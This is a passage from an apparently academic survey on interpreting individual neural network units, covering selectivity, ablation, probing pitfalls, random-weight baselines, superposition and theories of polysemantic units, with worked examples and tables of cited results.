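The largest of 365 losses will look large partly by chance, since each class had only 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's axes at random and removing the resulting directions instead of units. The largest losses were smaller for these directions, which suggests that the units differ from arbitrary directions in the layer. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

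Lakretz and colleagues' unit for singular number looked unimportant on real text but was necessary for difficult sentences. BLEU is also an average over a whole text, so a small drop in BLEU after removing a unit doesn't show that the unit is unimportant for tense or gender.

Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a unit responds to a nameable property. CIFAR-10 has four vehicle classes and six animal classes. A unit that is equally active for all vehicles and inactive for all animals detects vehicles perfectly, but it has μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 3/9, so its selectivity score is only 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features other than classes.

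Ablation can also understate a unit's role if other units carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They minimized

classification error − α × (mean selectivity of the units)

so that a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. At α = −3, selectivity was down to 0.12, and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Encouraging selectivity always hurt, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25 percent.

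The network could have satisfied the penalty by moving class information from single units to combinations of units, as in the earlier example of tense and number at 45 degrees. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity overall, not just in single units.

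This shows that an image classifier can do without much of the class selectivity it normally learns. An ordinarily trained network may still use its selective units, as the experiments of Zhou and colleagues suggest. Leavitt and Morcos caution that their results cover only image classifiers.

Donnelly and Roegiest found that removing the sentiment unit had little effect, and they find this hard to reconcile with the damage that Dalvi and colleagues saw from ablation. Redundancy could explain the difference, because Dalvi and colleagues removed many units together and Donnelly and Roegiest removed only one.

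The effect of ablating a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. In the CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean did more damage than fixing them at zero, probably because rectified units often output zero. For example, a unit that is 0 for 90 percent of images and 1 for the rest has a mean of 0.1. Fixing it at 0.1 changes its activation for every image, while fixing it at zero changes it for only 10 percent.

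### Meanings that change with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a Google transformer trained to fill in missing words. They recorded the activations of the 768 units in its final layer for each sentence, then listed the ten sentences in each dataset that activated each unit most.

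Unit 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in every dataset, but never the same one:

| Dataset | Top sentences for unit 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | Begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Describe someone taking out an object |

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or randomly drawn ones. Some of the top sentences came from units and others from random directions.

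| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns in the top sentences are mostly real, but they are just as common for random directions as for units. Across the four datasets, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so the same direction leads to a different neighbourhood in each. A simple classifier can tell the datasets apart from their activations. Annotators also added some patterns of their own, since some annotators were much quicker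 than others to see a pattern.

Some meanings held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In a single dataset, chance would produce such a trend for 1.7 percent of unit-word pairs. The trend appeared for 23 to 30 percent of pairs within single datasets, and for 1.9 percent in all four. The last figure is far above chance, because a chance trend would rarely recur in four datasets. Still, most trends did not carry over to all four.

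The result is a strong reason not to label units by their top examples, as Kádár and colleagues and Na and colleagues did. It is weaker evidence against the idea that individual units are meaningful. No rectifier or similar function acts separately on the 768 numbers in BERT's final output, so there was little reason to expect them to differ from random directions. By contrast, the units that Zhou and colleagues compared with random directions did pass through a rectifier.

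The company Goodfire published two posts presenting transformer units as more interpretable than researchers had assumed. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that this result depends on the prompts and documents Goodfire used. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

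The post suggests testing explanations on random gibberish, on sequences whose rule the model must work out from the prompt, on system prompts, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on "glitch tokens", which trigger strange behaviour. It also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's findings fail on such texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method also leaves these texts untested, because all four of their datasets consist of ordinary English.

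### Encoded and used information

Researchers usually judge a probe's ranking of units by how accurately a probe predicts a property from the top units. But a good probe can make a poor ranking look good, and high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) set out to measure these two separate problems in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*.

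They compared three ways to rank the 768 units in a layer of multilingual BERT:

- The linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues did for translation models.
- The Gaussian ranking describes each unit's activations by a bell curve for each label, then keeps adding whichever unit most improves the resulting classifier.
- The difference ranking needs no classifier. It calculates each unit's mean activation for every label and puts the units with the largest differences first.

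They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. For each, they paired the linear and Gaussian classifiers with all three rankings, the same rankings reversed, and a random one. With a given classifier, the proper ranking usually beat the random one, which beat the reversed one. But in about half the combinations, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. A comparison of accuracies would then have favoured whichever ranking was paired with the better classifier.

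The Gaussian classifier often scored highest by memorizing words. Antverg and Belinkov checked this with a control task, training the classifier to predict an arbitrary label assigned to each word. A classifier that predicts these labels well can also predict real ones well without using grammatical information. Memorization helps most with parts of speech, since pronouns and determiners are small sets of words.

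To test whether the model used the units, Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations and looked at which word the model then predicted. They counted a success if the prediction was another form of the same word with a different value for the property, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps". They first set the top units to zero, and it had almost no effect. In layer 2, they could usually ablate about 400 of the 768 units before the model made more errors. They then moved each chosen unit towards its mean for the desired label:

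new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the new label − mean for the old label)

The top-ranked unit received an α of 8, and lower-ranked units received smaller values. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving 50 units from the difference ranking changed 49 percent of the predictions to a wrong word, and 37 percent were the intended kind of change. Ablating the same 50 units caused errors in only 1 percent of cases, none of the intended kind.

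An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose ten units are each +1 for feminine and −1 for masculine, and a later layer adds them up. A feminine noun gives 10. Setting five of the units to zero leaves 5, which still indicates feminine. Shifting a single unit with α = 8 changes it from 1 to 1 + 8 × (−2) = −15, and the sum becomes −6, which indicates masculine. Ablation misses units that have backups, but a large shift can make one unit outweigh all the others, which it would never do in normal operation. The same doubt applies to the extreme values that Bau and colleagues needed for some tense changes.

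The table gives the success rates in layer 2, with the number of units moved in brackets. In each case, moving more units brought little further improvement.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best of the three for probing with few units but the worst here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it, and that the difference ranking is best at finding units the model uses. The second conclusion is less secure because the size of each unit's shift depends on the difference between the means, so a ranking that puts the largest differences first automatically selects the units that move farthest.

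### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using methods that were standard at the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of error in neural networks, using a BERT with random weights as its example. Although this model had learned nothing, many of its activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews at the usual 5 percent significance level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

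If a researcher tests 1,300 units for a property that none of them tracks, about 65 will pass at the 5 percent level. Correcting for the number of tests removes these chance correlations. A probe's success on an untrained network is harder to dismiss, because random weights don't erase the input. "Awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, so a probe can learn to distinguish them using information that is present in the network but wasn't learned through training.

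The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights and see whether the trained network does better. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + B)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For a claim about a single unit, a fair test compares the best unit in the trained network with the best unit in each random one, so that every search has the same number of chances to succeed.

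In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. For each of 100 learned directions per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation based on text examples that activated the direction. It then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other examples also activated the direction. The judgements were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

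For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, and fed this to a trained model. Scores fell almost to chance. The explanations therefore depend on some consistent structure in the text, but an untrained network can preserve that structure.

Heap and colleagues compared the directions found in trained and random models, using entropy to measure how widely each direction's activation was spread over different tokens. A direction that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the directions became more abstract. In the random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. An explanation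 such as "the word 'bank'" can be accurate for a random network, so a high explanation score doesn't show that training produced the direction. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

A test can also randomize the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left some of the autoencoder's weights at random values, and probes that used its five best directions did only 3 to 8 percent worse than with a fully trained autoencoder.

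Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether training matters, but not whether single units do, because a trained network could represent a property along a direction that isn't aligned with any single unit. To test whether units matter, the better baseline is a random rotation of the trained network's own activations, which preserves all the information and removes only its alignment with units. Zhou and colleagues used such a rotation, and some recent audits of language models use random directions for the same purpose.

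Even a causal test may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several sets of components that each reproduced a network's behaviour, and several interpretations of the same set. An ablation experiment can thus support the claim that a unit plays a given role without ruling out other accounts of the network.

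### Words with several senses

These tests mostly guard against calling a unit selective when it isn't, but the opposite mistake is also possible. A unit that responds to "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers looks polysemantic, but it may just be selective for that word.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied this with 407 nouns and verbs that have at least two clearly different senses. They measured how similar the activations of MLP units were for pairs of sentences in which the word, the sense, both or neither were the same. In all nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word in two senses gave more similar activations than two synonyms did. They summarize the difference as

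R = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word and sense − different word and sense)

If a shared word adds w to the similarity and a shared sense adds s, R is (w − s)/(w + s). In GPT-2, R falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. A shared word therefore adds about 6.5 times as much similarity as a shared sense at the start, and 1.8 times as much at the end. Much of the shared word's effect may come directly from the input, since R is already 0.713 for GPT-2's word vectors before any layer has processed them.

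Ait Hou and Hwa divided the difference between a unit's mean activations for a word's two senses by its standard deviation. They called a unit sense-selective if the result was above 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the unit was reasonably active. Fewer than 1 percent of the units in any layer of GPT-2 were sense-selective. They separately identified word detectors, which responded reliably to one word and less to others, without using information about senses. Of these, 67.3 percent were sense-blind and 0.1 percent were sense-selective.

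Probes identified word sense with 91.1 percent accuracy from sense-selective units, 68.9 percent from random units and 41.9 percent from sense-blind units. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because Ait Hou and Hwa seem to have chosen the units and tested the probes on the same sentences, which would raise accuracy for the selective units and lower it for the blind ones. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, accuracy was 89.8 percent for the most selective quarter of units and 83.6 percent for sense-blind units, so the blind units still contained a good deal of information about sense.

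Ablation gives more direct evidence. GPT-2 favoured words that fit the correct sense in 73 percent of held-out sentences. Replacing the activations of sense-selective units with their means lowered that share by 8 points, while doing the same to sense-blind units lowered it by less than 1 point.

In a dataset made up of words with several senses, about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated units labelled polysemantic by standard measures shared a word. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard score for GPT-2, on average only 10.4 percent of the units labelled polysemantic lost the label. They describe the correction as conservative, but on this evidence, confusion over word senses explains some but not most apparent polysemanticity.

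### What to report about a single unit

A claim that one unit tracks a property and that the network uses it should come with four kinds of evidence:

- A score on held-out data. Researchers often pick a unit because it scored highest, and part of that score is luck.
- The score of a random baseline after an equally thorough search. Rotated activations test whether the unit is special, and a network with random weights tests whether training matters.
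- The effect of ablation on the property itself, not only on overall accuracy or BLEU, together with the replacement value and the effect of ablating random units. If other units may carry the same information, this should include ablating them together.
- Results on a second dataset of a different kind, including moderate activations as well as the highest ones.

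## When theory predicts selective units

Single units stood out from random directions in Zhou and colleagues' image classifier but not in BERT's final output. Simple algebra shows how a rectifier could cause this difference.

### Why a unit can differ from other directions

Take a layer whose hidden units are plain weighted sums, h = Wx, and suppose that the next layer computes Vh. A rotation O is a table of weights that turns the axes without changing any lengths or angles, and its transpose Oᵀ turns them back. Replacing W with OW and V with VOᵀ gives

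VOᵀ · OWx = VWx

Each unit is now a mixture of the old units, but the output is the same for every input. If one version has a tense unit, countless others with the same prediction error have none, so minimizing that error does not favor the first. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis.

A rectifier between the two layers removes this freedom. Suppose two units have sums of 1 and −1, which the rectifier turns into 1 and 0. Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first can turn them into 1.41 and 0. The rectifier leaves those values unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the rotated network computes a different function. One can still reorder the units, or double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, but neither change mixes two units.

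Like the rectifier, an LSTM's gates create a privileged basis, in both the cell state and the hidden state. The update multiplies each entry of the cell state by its own forget gate, so a rotated state would need gates that act on mixtures of entries. The sign of a unit is still arbitrary, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of the weights that produce a unit's proposed content and the weights that read its hidden state leaves the network's output unchanged. This is why a retrained sentiment unit could have the opposite sign and a number unit could store "singular" as a negative value.

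In a transformer, the hidden units of the MLP layers have a privileged basis, whether they use a rectifier or a SwiGLU gate. According to Elhage and colleagues, word vectors and the residual stream do not have one. The queries and keys within an attention head also lack one, because the head uses them only through the product QKᵀ, which stays the same when both are rotated in the same way.

A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a unit means, but the answer may not be simple. Elhage and colleagues see a privileged basis and superposition as opposing influences, with superposition pushing features away from single units.

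### More features than units

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a network that compresses a list of n features into m hidden units and then tries to restore the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column Wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i. In the data, a feature is usually absent (0) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, weighting each feature's error by its importance Iᵢ.

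Without the final rectifier, the network never gains by storing more than m features. Its loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows when their directions overlap, because each feature then changes the values read for the others. If the network represents more features than it has units, some directions must overlap. In the linear network, this overlap always adds at least as much to the second sum as the extra features remove from the first.

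The rectifier changes this because it turns negative disturbances into zero. If two features have opposite directions and only one is present, the other's reading is negative before the rectifier and correctly zero after it. Elhage and colleagues found that a model with five features and two units stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the model stored four, in two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

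The smallest case has one unit and two features, each independently present with probability p. For simplicity, let a feature that is present always have the value 1. If the unit holds the first feature minus the second, and the bias is zero, the results are as follows:

| Features present | Probability | Unit | Restored features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
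| first only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Sharing the unit gives an average error of 2p². The alternative is to dedicate the unit to the first feature and always guess the same value for the second. The best constant guess is the second feature's average, p, which gives an average error equal to the feature's variance, p(1 − p). Sharing gives less error when 2p² < p(1 − p), or when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.5, the average error is 0.5 with sharing and 0.25 with a dedicated unit. At p = 0.01, it is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.0099 with a dedicated unit, about fifty times as much.

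The figure of 1/3 depends on what each code may adjust. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same case but guess zero for the missing feature. Dedicating the unit then gives a loss of p, and the two codes have equal loss at p = 1/2. They are also equal at 1/2 if the guess is p but the shared code can tune its bias and the length of its weights, which lowers its loss to 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²). In every version, sharing is better for rare features because it fails only when both occur together.

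Whether two features should share a unit also depends on their relative importance. Suppose errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, where I is at most 1. With zero bias, sharing the unit gives a loss of (1 + I)p², and dropping the second feature gives a loss of I·p(1 − p). Sharing therefore gives the lower loss when p < I/(1 + 2I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, it gets a share of the unit only if each feature is present less than one time in twelve. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size with different values of p and I and found sharp transitions between ignoring a feature, sharing the unit and dedicating it.

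A unit of this kind might be positive for Basque text and negative for chemical formulas. The unit looks incoherent to a person, but the network loses little by combining the two features because they hardly ever occur together. Shi and colleagues also show that a linear probe would explain exactly half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are, whereas a readout with a rectifier recovers both almost perfectly. A weak result from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a property is missing from the network.

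The one-unit case cannot show whether features line up with units, since there is only one axis. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a second rectifier, on the hidden layer, and used ten features and five units. For each setting, they trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Chance that a feature is present | Units with one feature | Features stored |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 |
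| 20 to 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 7 |
| 5 to 8% | 0 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 10 |

Selective and polysemantic units can thus coexist in one network, with the most important features getting their own units. In the sparsest setting, each feature has a different pair of units, and five units form exactly ten pairs.

Elhage and colleagues point out an odd weakness in this model. Restoring a list doesn't require a rectifier in the hidden layer, so training pushes the network to avoid the rectifier's effect, for example by giving every unit a large positive bias where possible. They therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which does require a rectifier, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six units, the network gave each feature two units, one for positive and one for negative values. In other settings, it could compute absolute values for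 features in superposition. They consider it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Feature sparsity thus favours polysemantic units, whereas training methods that impose sparse activations or sparse weights are meant to make units less polysemantic. Whether "sparsity makes units interpretable" is true therefore depends on the kind of sparsity. An L1 penalty on activations, for example, can discourage a model from spreading a feature over several units. For a feature of length 1, the penalty is 1 if the feature sits in a single unit, but about 1.41 if it is spread evenly over two, with an activation of about 0.71 in each. In small models, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that too weak a penalty left units more polysemantic and too strong a penalty hurt performance.

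### Dividing up a limited number of dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe the same trade-off as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension devoted to it. The capacity is 1 if no other feature's direction overlaps with the feature's own direction, Wᵢ. Two features in opposite directions each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three features at 120 degrees in a plane each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities of all features can never add up to more than the number of units.

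The best way to allocate limited capacity is to give each additional bit to the feature where it reduces the loss most. If the benefit of extra capacity falls as a feature gets more of it, several features can share capacity. If the benefit rises, it is best to give each feature either full capacity or none, so no features share.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network with quadratic units that has to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The outcome depends on their kurtosis k, the average of x⁴, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. Below k = 3, each feature gets a full dimension or nothing. Above it,

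Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3), cut off at 0 and 1

where λ is the price of capacity, set so that the total equals the number of units. Suppose there are two units, k is 11, and four features have importances of 1.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The price is then 1, and the capacities are 1, 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The most important feature gets a dimension to itself, the next two share one, and the network ignores the last. With k at 3 or below, the first two features would get a dimension each.

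Suppose a feature is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a positive or negative value of fixed size, with equal probability. Its kurtosis is 1/p, so the threshold of 3 corresponds to p = 1/3, which is also the value in the one-unit case with zero bias. This agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two networks perform different tasks. However, Scherlis and colleagues found that their predictions roughly matched trained two-layer networks with several other activation functions.

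However, capacity alone doesn't predict selective units. Rotating W doesn't change any Cᵢ or the quadratic network's output, which is ‖Wx‖² plus a constant. The theory predicts which features get their own dimension, but explaining why that dimension should be a unit also requires a privileged basis.

For language, both theories suggest looking for units selective for properties that are important and present at most words. Position in the sentence is one such property, and some of the clearest units in the encoders Bau and colleagues studied did track it. This supports the theories only loosely, because position is not a feature that switches on and off, and the units could have arisen for other reasons.

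### Polysemantic units by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2023) argue in *Incidental polysemanticity* that superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic units, and that some would form even in a layer wide enough to give each feature its own unit. The random starting weights make some units respond slightly more to a given feature than others do, and training amplifies the difference. If one unit happens to have the largest weight for two features, it may end up representing both, even when other units are free.

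They show this in a network like that of Elhage and colleagues, but with no biases, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, and only one feature present in each input. Training pushes every weight in a feature's direction up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes it down by a constant amount. Ignoring constant factors, a positive weight w of feature i changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ

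Suppose λ is 0.05 and ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.5. A weight of 0.2 then grows at a rate of 0.05, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.025. The threshold between growing and shrinking is λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²), which is 0.1 here. This threshold rises as ‖Wᵢ‖ increases, until only one weight remains.

With n features and m units, two given features have their largest starting weight on the same unit with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of these collisions is about n²/2m. In half of them, the two weights have opposite signs, so the rectifier can separate the features, as in the one-unit case, and the unit continues to represent both. If the signs match, the features interfere and the unit stops representing at least one of them. For 100 features and 1,000 units, this predicts about five collisions and two or three lasting polysemantic units. For 100 features and 100 units,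 it predicts about 25 lasting polysemantic units. The experiments of Lecomte and colleagues fit this estimate well.

Removing this effect by adding units takes a great many of them, because collisions become unlikely only when m is around n². A hundred features would need about 10,000 units, even though 100 units would be enough to make superposition unnecessary. Lecomte and colleagues suggest a remedy that should need fewer units, though they had not tested it. The idea is to copy a polysemantic unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise and train further, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

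A reader objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If two features are sometimes both present, sharing a unit causes errors that push training to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues replied that unrelated features seldom occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should measure how much this matters. The reader also asked why the penalty was needed. They answered that without it one could rotate the hidden layer freely, so it would make little sense to ask what one unit represents. The penalty therefore aligns features with units, but also locks in cases where features share a unit by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later version of the work, reports that noise in the units can have a similar effect.

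### Polysemantic units without superposition

A polysemantic unit is thus weak evidence of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) lists three other explanations. The simplest is rotation, as in the example of tense and number. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of superposition, which requires overlapping directions and a single readout that can recover all the features.

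The network may also represent a property in a way that no direction captures. For example, a number that can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 could encode two yes-or-no properties as binary digits, and the second digit would alternate between 0 and 1 as the number rises. Or the network may have memorized its data in a dense code that doesn't consist of features. Chan thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce extreme versions of such codes, and notes that the success of linear probes and steering suggests that networks represent a lot of information linearly.

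A commenter on the post added that a unit may track a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. A unit for entropy would respond to both warm systems and two gases mixing, which might look unrelated to someone who has never studied thermodynamics. Shared spelling may also explain why a unit responds to things that look unrelated, as Ait Hou and Hwa showed for words with several senses.

Chan thinks that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers see, and has no example of polysemanticity without it in a real model. In a few small networks, though, Chan found polysemantic solutions with zero error even when the layer was wide enough for every feature to have its own unit. The distinction matters in practice because a suitable rotation can give each feature its own axis if the features are merely rotated, but not if there are more features than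 units. Chan notes that most work on disentangled representations assumes a small number of factors, so its methods may solve only the easier problem of rotated features.

### Energy costs and ranges

Some theories explain why a network would use one unit per factor even when it could mix several factors in each unit. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington and colleagues (2022) explain why some brain cells respond to only one factor by combining two constraints on those cells, that their firing rates cannot be negative and that firing uses energy.

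Suppose all four combinations of tense and number are equally common, and each unit's activation is raised just enough that it never falls below zero. In the selective code, the two units have activations tense + 1 and number + 1. The mixed code rotates the two factors by 45 degrees and needs a larger increase, because their sum has a lower minimum than either factor.

| Word | Selective code | Mixed code |
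|---|---|---|
| were | 2, 2 | 2.83, 1.41 |
| was | 2, 0 | 1.41, 2.83 |
| are | 0, 2 | 1.41, 0 |
| is | 0, 0 | 0, 1.41 |
| Average sum of squares | 4 | 6 |

If energy is measured as the sum of squared activations, the selective code uses a third less energy than the other. Without the ban on negative values, neither code would need an increase and both would use an energy of 2, so there would be no reason to prefer either. Neither constraint therefore favors the selective code without the other.

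The factors do not have to be statistically independent. Dorrell and colleagues (2024) show in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that the best code depends on which combinations of extreme values occur. In their setting, if every pair of factors reaches all four corners (high-high, high-low, low-high and low-low), the best code gives each factor its own units. For example, if past tense went with plural and present tense with singular 90 percent of the time, the penalties for the two codes would still be 4 and 6, because the minimum values that set the required increase would be the same.

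The opposite can happen when corners are missing. Suppose two factors each take the values −1, 0 and 1, but exactly one is nonzero at a time. If the four possible cases are equally common, the factors are uncorrelated. The selective code now has a cost of 3 and the mixed one only 2, because the sum of the factors never falls below −1. Mixing may therefore be the better code for a model trained on text where two properties exclude each other, much as superposition predicts for features that never occur together.

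Dorrell and colleagues prove their main result for factors that are single numbers and a squared energy cost, and extend it to other costs and to factors with several dimensions, such as angles. For language models, the assumptions about the network matter more. Rectified MLP units meet the requirement that activations be nonnegative, but LSTM states and SwiGLU units can be negative. Whittington and colleagues also note that machine learning researchers usually penalize weights and less often activations. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect selective units in a rectified layer trained with an activation penalty, but a weaker reason to expect them in most of the models that people have examined.

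### Holding several things in memory

Distributed codes can become ambiguous when a network must hold several items at once. Suppose four words have the patterns 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101 over four units. The first two words add up to 1111, and so do the last two, so the sum doesn't reveal which pair the network is holding. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. Giving each word its own unit avoids it. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues reported that a recurrent network trained to hold several words at once learned selective units, and proposed that the cortex has selective cells for the same reason.

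This seemed to conflict with the usual view that networks need distributed codes to handle new inputs. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) tested the two ideas together. Each word had three letters, with ten choices for each position, giving 1,000 possible words. A recurrent network with 200 hidden units read a list of one to nine words and then had to repeat it in order. It trained on a vocabulary of either 30 or 300 words until it repeated half of the six-word lists correctly. For comparison, they trained the same network on single words.

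They scored each unit for each letter by subtracting its highest activation among words without the letter from its lowest activation among words with it. A score above zero means the unit separates the two groups perfectly, which is a much stricter test than a difference in means.

| Training | Vocabulary | New words | Units scoring above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 81% correct | none |
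| Single words | 300 | 100% correct | none |
| Lists | 30 | almost always wrong | none |
| Lists | 300 | nearly as good as familiar words | 33 |

The 33 units covered 23 of the 30 letters, and 14 letters had a unit that scored 0.5 or more. One unit's activation was close to 1 for every word with a "k" and close to 0 for every other word. Four of the 33 were less active when their letter was present. Bowers and colleagues repeated all the simulations five times, and selective units appeared only with lists and the large vocabulary.

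Their explanation is that a network with a small vocabulary can resolve an ambiguous sum by choosing the most likely combination of familiar words, which fails on new words. With 300 words, too many combinations fit the same sum, so the network has to represent letters separately, and it can then recall new words too. Selective units would then result from the need to hold several words at once rather than the need to handle new ones, since the network trained on single words handled new words well without selective units.

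The one-unit case suggests a related reason. A given first letter occurs in about 10 percent of single words, but in 47 percent (1 − 0.9⁶) of six-word lists. The features are therefore much less sparse for a network that has to hold the whole list, and sharing units does more harm. This comparison is rough, and it doesn't explain the effect of vocabulary, because the letters are about equally common in both vocabularies.

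Bowers and colleagues also removed the selective units one by one. On average, the network failed on 25 percent of the words for which the removed unit should have been necessary, and on almost none of the others. The effect varied widely between units. Two units responded to "i". Removing the one with a score of 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an "i", while removing the one with 0.99 had no effect. Redundancy cannot fully explain why some removals had no effect, because removing the only unit for "x" did no harm either.

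Later work from the same university casts doubt on the explanation. Martin's doctoral thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021), includes experiments on recurrent models of short-term memory, among them LSTMs. It found that a greater risk of ambiguous sums did not produce more highly selective units. A more systematic task, in which similar inputs belong to the same class and different inputs to different classes, did raise selectivity.

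Martin tested this partly on images of handwritten digits. When Martin shuffled images among some of the digit classes, so that each contained a random mixture, units became less selective for those classes. In the opposite experiment, Martin gave some digits a four-pixel marker that identified the class perfectly. The selectivity score is 1 when a unit separates one class perfectly. Its average was 0.52 without markers, 0.57 with two digits marked, 0.60 with five, 0.57 with eight and 0.55 with all ten. Markers raised the average in every case, but marking more digits did not always raise it further, and Martin could not explain why.

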